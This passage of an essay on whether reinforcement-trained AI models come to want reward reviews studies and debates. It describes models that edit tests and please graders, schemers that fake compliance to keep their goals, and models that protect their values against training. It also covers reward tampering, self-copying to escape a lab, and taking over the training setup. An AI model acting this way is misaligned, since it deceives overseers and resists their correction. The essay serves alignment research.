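|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

The invented documents never mentioned editing tests. Learning only that trick would not have made a model respond to the grader's preferred style of list, so the training seems to have made gpt-oss-120b more responsive to graders in general. This agrees with a separate observation by Redwood's researchers that gpt-oss-120b learned reward-seeking faster than Kimi K2.5 did.

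The size of the effect in gpt-oss-120b may not be typical. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that producing cheating by reinforcement on about 750 coding problems was harder than expected. In separate experiments that trained models on examples, the tendency to cheat carried over to new problems much more readily in GPT-OSS models than in Qwen 3 models.

Højmark and colleagues had to adjust the documents and the training many times before the method worked reliably, so a small gap in a new model could mean that the procedure had failed. Training on false documents might also change a model in ways they didn't check. Chance variation between training runs seems to be a smaller problem. When they repeated one setting five times on a smaller model, the rates at the end of training differed by only four percentage points, though the sets of documents overlapped heavily.

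### What the grader gap leaves open

The grader gap doesn't show whether a model wants approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as preventing developers from changing its goals. When being graded, both kinds of model do what they think the grader rewards, and Højmark and colleagues deliberately count both as reward-seeking.

A grader's judgement is also distinct from the reward that the training algorithm uses to update the model. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes a hypothetical bug that lets a model overwrite this reward, even though its code fails the tests and its recorded score stays low. A model that wanted the reward would use the bug, but one that wanted the grader to think well of its code would not.

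The o3 experiments don't offer this choice, or a choice between reward and completing the task. In the promise test, the model could get the reward and complete the task by breaking its word, and in the style tests it could complete the task either way. The results therefore fall short of what Turner would accept as spontaneous reward optimisation. He would want a model to choose more reward over completing the task more than 70% of the time, across varied tasks. It would also have to try to influence the reward signal, after ordinary training that hadn't told it to maximise reward.

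Redwood Research adds several motives that are easily confused with reward-seeking because they would also do well in training. A model might want the most reward over a whole *episode*, meaning all the actions that share a reward. Or it might care only about how strongly training reinforces its current action. In simple policy-gradient training, that depends on the *return*, the discounted sum of the rewards from that action onwards:

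G(t) = r(t) + γr(t+1) + γ²r(t+2) + …

Suppose a model takes two actions and gets a reward of 1 after each, with γ = 1. It could instead use its second action to edit a record so that the first reward becomes 5 and the second becomes 0. The total for the episode would rise from 2 to 5, but the return on the second action would fall from 1 to 0. A model that wanted reward over the episode would edit the record, and one that wanted the return on its current action would not. However, language models usually get a single reward at the end, in which case both motives lead to the same behaviour.

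Other models might give up reward to get what they want. One might want developers to keep using it, whatever its score. A *schemer* would want to stay in use to achieve some further goal, and would please graders only while that helped.

Redwood Research discusses using "honest tests" to distinguish some of these motives. Developers would truthfully offer a model full control over its own training in an isolated system and see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. A model that cared only about reward in the current episode should accept, even if nobody would ever use it again. A schemer would have good reason to decline. But the test requires the model to believe the offer, and it may suspect that developers will step in and train it to behave differently. Models trained to pass such tests might learn to distrust the offer or develop motives that are harder to detect.

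Researchers disagree about how to interpret the o3 checkpoint's behaviour. In the discussion of the toy environment, one participant argued that a coherent schemer wouldn't follow so obvious a hint, because it would give itself away. The reply was that the checkpoint had been through no safety training, so it had little reason to expect bad consequences from being caught. Developers also don't usually retrain a model from scratch over this kind of misbehaviour. The chain of thought doesn't settle the disagreement, because it is often so long and convoluted that it supports almost any interpretation.

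The reply shows that a model that follows the hint could still have a hidden goal, but it gives no evidence of one. The person who replied also doubted that this checkpoint was coherently pursuing a long-term goal, because it couldn't yet carry out long tasks. A more capable model that behaved the same way would be harder to judge.

### What reward changes inside a model

In *How's it going?*, Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026) studied how reinforcement changes a model's internal representations. They trained several language models to move through a text maze whose tiles were emoji with no obvious good or bad meaning. One kind of tile added 20 points, another subtracted 10 and a third subtracted 0.1. The maze showed only the emoji, so the models had to learn from training which tiles were worth reaching.

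As a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. Han and colleagues averaged these for paths that ended on each kind of tile, then found one direction in the activations that distinguished rewarded paths from the rest and another that distinguished punished paths. They compared the two directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposites. The lowest values ranged from −0.13 to −0.23 across the models before training, and from −0.84 to −0.95 after it. Training had made the two directions close to opposite, although the models could have learned reward and punishment as separate categories.

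These directions also affected behaviour unrelated to mazes. When Han and colleagues added the punishment direction to a model's activations, its answers about how it was feeling became more negative. Its responses expressed doubt about correct solutions to arithmetic problems, sometimes in long loops, and it refused harmless requests more often. The reward direction had the opposite effects.

The same directions worked in models that had never been in the maze and, more weakly, in models that had only been pretrained. Han and colleagues conclude that reinforcement used an existing axis rather than creating one. They think the axis represents "functional welfare", meaning how well things are going for the system relative to its goals, but they don't claim that the models feel anything. In one test, a user truthfully told the model whether it had answered a question correctly, and the model's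 position on the axis differed between right and wrong answers.

This suggests how rewards in one narrow task could affect a model's behaviour much more widely, but it is weaker evidence that models want reward. Most of the effects also appeared when Han and colleagues trained a model to imitate good paths through the maze without any reward, so the axis doesn't respond only to a reward signal. A position on the axis may be closer to a value estimate, since the model represents some tiles as better than others. The model could choose the better tile without representing the points. To find out whether it wanted to be at the good end of the axis, researchers would have to give it a way to move there without reaching the tile.

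## How far the biological evidence carries over to AI

Tests on AI models have rarely offered a clean choice between reward and a finished task, so people who argue about future systems still rely heavily on what they know about humans and animals. Their arguments mostly take one of four forms:

- People learn by reinforcement and care about the world, so AI systems will too.
- Rats press levers for brain stimulation, so an AI system will seize control of its reward.
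- People refuse drugs they have never tried, so a capable AI system will protect the values it already has.
- Addiction shows that contact with the reward signal captures a learner.

Biology seems to support opposite predictions here, depending on whether one thinks of a devoted parent or a rat with an electrode.

### Is human concern for the world good evidence?

In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, the AI researcher Ngo used the human case to argue that reward would be a hard goal for an AI system to learn, because it is abstract and isn't among the images and text the system takes in while it works. Similarly, people care about things they can observe, such as pain and pleasure, and hardly at all about the wiring between their reward centres and the rest of the brain.

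Turner defended the comparison. Humans, like many other animals, learn by reinforcement, and they care about many things besides the signals that train them. He took this as evidence that reinforcement tends to produce learners that care about the world. Paul Christiano, another AI researcher, replied that it was "incredibly weak evidence".

Their disagreement comes down to one probability. Suppose reinforcement learners usually care about reward. How likely is it that humans would care about the world anyway? By Bayes' rule, the odds that learners mostly care about other things change like this:

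new odds = old odds × P(humans care about the world | learners mostly care about other things) / P(humans care about the world | learners usually care about reward)

The numerator can't exceed 1, so the denominator limits how much the odds can grow. In Christiano's example, the denominator is 0.8, so the odds can grow by a factor of at most 1/0.8 = 1.25. (He attaches the 80% to the opposite assumption, that learners don't usually care about reward, but this seems to be a slip, because the limit of 1.25 would not follow from it.) Turner's estimate is 0.2, which allows a factor of up to 5.

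| Chance that humans would care about the world even if learners usually cared about reward | Largest factor | Starting from 50% | Starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (Christiano's example) | 1.25 | 56% | 24% |
| 0.2 (Turner) | 5 | 83% | 56% |

Christiano thinks the true effect is even smaller. He shifts his odds on how AI systems trained by reinforcement will behave by less than 10%, which would raise an even chance to 52% at most.

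His reason is that evolution selected animals over millions of generations for what they achieved in the world. If ordinary reinforcement learning produced animals that cared only about reward, evolution could have used an unusual version of it or added other mechanisms. One critic of Turner's essay cites the fear of death and the wish for one's children to succeed as desires that don't look like products of an innate reward.

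Asterisk's *the sweet lesson of neuroscience* divides the brain into a part that learns during the animal's lifetime and a mostly hardwired part that sets the goals, priorities and reward signals that shape the learning. Byrnes, whose work the article discusses, thinks the human case is still relevant to AI, because any program for a reinforcement learner also contains code that computes the reward and sets up the network, and programmers still call the whole thing reinforcement learning. That seems fair, but it suggests that the human case is evidence mainly about learners with a similar hardwired part, and nobody yet knows how to write that part down.

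Turner doubts that evolution had to add much to keep people from wanting only reward. He imagines an ancestor who wanted only the rewarding feelings of eating bread, having sex and watching his son being born. The best way to get those feelings was to do those things, so he might have left as many descendants as someone who cared about the bread and the son themselves. He could even have been a reliable friend, if he found his friends' success rewarding. He might have taken shortcuts, such as masturbating instead of finding a partner, but many people masturbate, and evolution hasn't eliminated it.

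Vivek Hebbar, who also took part in the discussion, asked whether such a man would die for his children. Turner answered that he probably wouldn't, though a learned drive to keep a child safe might lead to the same act. He counted this as perhaps one bit of evidence against his position, which doubles the odds on the other side. Applying that directly to his 0.2 raises the odds from 1:4 to 1:2, and the probability to 0.33. The largest factor would then be 3, enough to raise an even chance to 75%.

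Neither Turner nor Christiano had data for his number. The strong point of Turner's story is that our ancestors had few ways to get the reward signal without the outcome, so evolution had few opportunities to select against people who would have preferred the signal. But this also weakens his evidence, because ordinary behaviour then can't show whether people care about the signal or the outcome. We have to rely on unusual choices, such as whether to enter the experience machine, and people choose both ways. Christiano thinks people care about reward more than he would have guessed from the amount of reinforcement learning they do.

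Results from AI models can also now outweigh the human example in either direction. Højmark and colleagues found that one model sided with its grader more as training went on, a result that doesn't depend on guesses about evolution.

### From the rat's lever to a reward button

Rats worked hard for brain stimulation once they had felt it, using electrodes and levers that experimenters had built. Byrnes expects something similar from an AI system that learns as a brain does. In *Reward button alignment*, he considers a button that gives such a system reward whenever a person presses it. He thinks the system would come to want the button pressed, much as people get hooked on a drug, but only after a few "hits". Telling it about the button wouldn't be enough, because the hits are what change the value estimates it plans with.

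The rat experiments give some support to the prediction that AI systems will seize their reward, because a system that wanted the button pressed would have a reason to take control of the button. But Byrnes thinks the system might stop at the button. If a wire ran from the button through a wall, breaking the wall and short-circuiting the wire would produce the same signal, but by the system's present values it would destroy the thing the system wants most. But if the system short-circuited the wire once, it would want to do it again.

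A critic objected that this was too fragile because it depended on how intelligent the system was. The critic argued that a less intelligent system might be content to watch a video of someone pressing the button, a more intelligent one would insist on a real press, and one only slightly more intelligent than that might trace the wire to the reward itself. Byrnes replied that the video would bring no reward, so a system that kept learning would soon lose interest. He compared it to a depressed person who puts on jazz, finds she no longer enjoys it, and stops putting it on.

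This explains why the system would learn to prefer a real press to a video, but not why it would prefer the button to the wire, because a press and a current in the wire always occur together in training. The critic thinks evolution settled this in humans by making them care about reality in a particular way. If so, an AI system trained only by reinforcement would lack that protection. Byrnes answers that the system judges the plan to cut into the wall before it has felt the result, so it uses values that the wire has not yet changed.

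The rats can't settle this disagreement, because none of them could have planned to get an electrode.

### Refusing a drug when someone else chooses the trials

Byrnes's case of the untried drug shows that a learner can turn down a reward because of its existing values. A person can avoid a drug for life, but a model in training has much less control over what it tries. Developers choose its tasks and make it attempt many of them repeatedly, with some randomness in its answers. If the model happened to fool the grader in one attempt out of 10,000, it would do so about 100 times in a million attempts, and each success would make the trick more likely. A capable model might avoid the trick on purpose, but only if it recognised the trick in time and already disliked it.

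It is also less clear that we should welcome such resistance in an AI system. Refusing an addictive drug seems wise to the person who refuses it, but *Reward Function Design* considers the programmer's position. Someone who takes disulfiram is changing their own reward function to suit their current values. If an AI system did this, its programmer would find it harder to predict what the system would end up trying to do. Byrnes would be glad if AI systems avoided wireheading, but he worries that they might lock in their values before those values match what the programmers intended.

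A system might protect its values by accepting a reward as well as by refusing one. A commenter on Turner's essay imagined a system that wants raspberries but expects to be rewarded for collecting blueberries. It could avoid blueberries so that it doesn't come to want them, or it could collect them so that training puts no pressure on it to change and it keeps wanting raspberries.

Byrnes thinks the right strategy depends on how the system learns. In a brain that learns continuously, eating blueberries raises the value the brain assigns to them, so the system should avoid them. If training instead favours whole policies that score well at the end of an episode, it works more like evolution, and a policy survives by scoring well. Similarly, an animal that had a gene for liking raspberries and wanted them to go on being eaten could do well by having as many offspring as possible.

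Language models usually get their reward at the end of an episode, so their training seems closer to the second case. A model protecting its values might then collect every available reward, unlike the person who refuses the drug. One participant suggested training a system with both kinds of update and telling it which kind applied to each episode. If the system consistently earned more reward when whole policies were at stake, it would probably be reasoning about its own training.

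### Does contact capture the learner?

"Capture" is too strong a word for what drugs do to most people. About five in six people who had tried cocaine had never become dependent on it, and most people who do become dependent eventually recover. Most rats chose sweet water over cocaine.

Some of what helps people recover from drug use may be missing when a model learns to cheat. A drug user's brain adapts to the drug, and growing problems at work and at home give the user new reasons to quit. A flawed grader, by contrast, can give full marks for the same trick every time. In REINFORCE, if a model always cheats and always gets a reward r of 1, the baseline b also rises to 1, so r − b becomes 0 and the policy stops changing. The policy doesn't move back towards honest work unless something in the training penalizes cheating or favors honest work. A model that discovers a cheat during training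 could therefore be less likely to stop than most drug users are.

Doctors can't return a patient to an earlier state, but developers can correct the grader and go back to a checkpoint from before the model learned to exploit its errors. This only helps if the developers notice the problem, and they may also be fooled by a trick that the grader scores highly.

It is also uncertain what a model that got hooked early would want once it became much more capable. A commenter on Byrnes's button proposal pointed out that many addicted people want to stop wanting the drug, while others want to find a better one. He therefore doubted that a system exposed to the button would keep wanting it pressed as it became more capable.

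### Which kind of concept comes first

Children love their parents and favourite foods long before they learn that the brain has a reward system. But Turner conceded in 2025 that language models learn about reward before reinforcement learning begins. This makes them more likely to seek reward than the human evidence suggests.

It is hard to say how much more likely this is. According to another participant in Ngo's discussion, reward would most easily become a system's main goal if the system learned to act on accurate predictions of reward before anything else. A system that already wanted gold coins wouldn't stop wanting them just because it had found a better predictor of its reward. Pretraining teaches a model about honesty, friendship and careful work, and reinforcement could strengthen those ideas before the model learns to act on predictions of reward.

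Ngo compared reward to genes. People find it easier to care about their children, whom they can see, than about their genes. Christiano thought the comparison was poor because humans didn't know about genes while they were evolving, whereas models will understand reward while they are being trained. He suggested comparing the wish to have children with the wish to leave a legacy after death. Many people have both wishes, although nobody observes their own legacy.

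Turner has proposed a way to test how much reward-seeking depends on what a model learns about AI in pretraining. If researchers ever produce a model that clearly prioritizes reward, they could repeat the training on a model whose pretraining text contained nothing about AI. If that model also sought reward, reinforcement alone would be the more likely cause.

### Learning that stops

Brains keep learning throughout life, while developers often fix a model's weights before they release it. Such a model might still take direct control of its reward if it already wanted to, but it couldn't become addicted to doing so, because the signal would no longer change it. This makes addiction a poor guide to these models. They also can't learn from disappointment the way the woman with the jazz record does.

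Once training stops, it may not be clear what "reward" refers to. Turner imagines an AI system that copies itself to another site just before an explosion destroys the original laboratory and the place where its reward was recorded. It is unclear what reward the system got for copying itself. Christiano agrees that such cases are ambiguous but thinks ordinary ones aren't. Developers often train on a random sample of a model's everyday work, so "reward" can mean what the model would get if they happened to pick the present episode.

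Ajeya Cotra, whose essay on AI takeover Ngo was criticising, also finds this question natural. She gives roughly even odds that an AI system would come to care about some version of reward, partly because she expects developers to keep training systems while people use them. Brains also keep learning while in use, so the more developers train systems this way, the more relevant the evidence on addiction becomes.

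Ngo objected that a system that cared about reward might misbehave just enough to get its episode into the training data if it knew that only episodes with bad behaviour were included. Christiano replied that training would discourage this, because those episodes would earn low rewards.

### Rewards for thoughts

In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes argues that people can get a reward just by thinking. Someone who realises that a confusing remark from an hour ago was a compliment feels the reward at that moment, even though nothing around them has changed.

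He thinks brains work this way because evolution could build a circuit that detects a large spider in plain view but not one that detects a spider hidden nearby. If only the sight of a spider produced a negative signal, people could stop it by closing their eyes. A signal that also responds to the belief that a spider is nearby keeps them worried until the spider is gone. For the same reason, a friend's suffering can hurt even when the friend is far away.

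Most AI reward functions respond only to a system's visible behavior and its results. Byrnes calls these "behaviorist", and he thinks they can't separate a penalty for lying from a penalty for getting caught. He imagines an all-powerful being that offers his spouse a bubble tea if he lets it destroy a planet of happy aliens, and no one would ever find out. He would refuse, and on his account of sympathy the thought of the aliens would itself be painful. An AI system that had always gained from breaking rules undetected would not have learned a comparable aversion.

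This is a reason to expect AI systems to care less about the world than people do. It more clearly suggests that they will care about what their graders can see than that they will care about the reward signal.

Because people get rewards for thoughts, they can easily reward themselves. Byrnes suspects that some people imagine how good they look to others as often as 10,000 times a day, and get a little reward each time. This is a mild kind of wireheading, since they get the reward without the admiration that would normally trigger it. A model whose reward comes only from an outside grader can't reward itself just through its thoughts.

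### A grader within reach

A person needs a drug or a surgeon to directly access their reward signal, but an AI model may be working on the same computers as its grader, and some models have already tampered with timers or tests. Easier access makes a model more likely to come across its reward signal by accident, and it gives a model that already wants reward a way to seek it directly.

The grader's mistakes matter even if the model never tampers with the reward mechanism. In the chain Christiano describes, the model does the task, people believe it did, it receives a high reward, and training changes the model. People sometimes misjudge the work, so training includes cases in which doing the task and seeming to have done it lead to different rewards. In those cases, a model that aims to be judged successful will earn more reward than one that aims to do the task.

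Even a small advantage can add up. Suppose a grader wrongly rejects good work on one task in ten, so a model that simply does its tasks earns 0.9 on average, while one that aims at the verdict always earns 1. Let p be the share of attempts in which the model aims at the verdict, with p controlled by a single number θ, as in the REINFORCE lever example. The average change in θ per attempt is

α × p(1 − p) × (1 − 0.9)

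With α = 0.5, p takes about 2,200 attempts to reach 50% if it starts at 1%, and about 200,000 if it starts at 0.01%. Real training has other influences too. Byrnes mentions regularisation, which favours some policies regardless of their reward and could cancel out a small advantage.

These mistakes teach a model to aim at the grader's judgement. If that judgement always agrees with the number used in training, they can't teach the model to prefer the number. Ngo thinks that going from earning reward by doing tasks to earning it by taking over the training setup is a big step. He also points out that a model could take that step and then stop, for instance by rewriting its grader to give top marks. Christiano replied that this would already be a seizure of power, and that training the model not to take over in response would leave people with one that takes power and keeps it.

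### Planning and habit

Turner's original argument was about model-free training, while people combine stored habits with plans. One of the critics who expect capable planners to seek reward argues that language models may still plan much as people do, despite their model-free reinforcement training, because they learned to write from people.

If that is right, language models resemble people more than their training algorithm suggests, but they won't necessarily seek reward. A model that can plan can foresee that a trick would bring reward, and also that the trick would change its goals. People use the same ability to find drugs and to avoid them. How a model uses it depends on the standard it applies when comparing plans, and people got their standards from a reward function that no AI developer has been able to copy.
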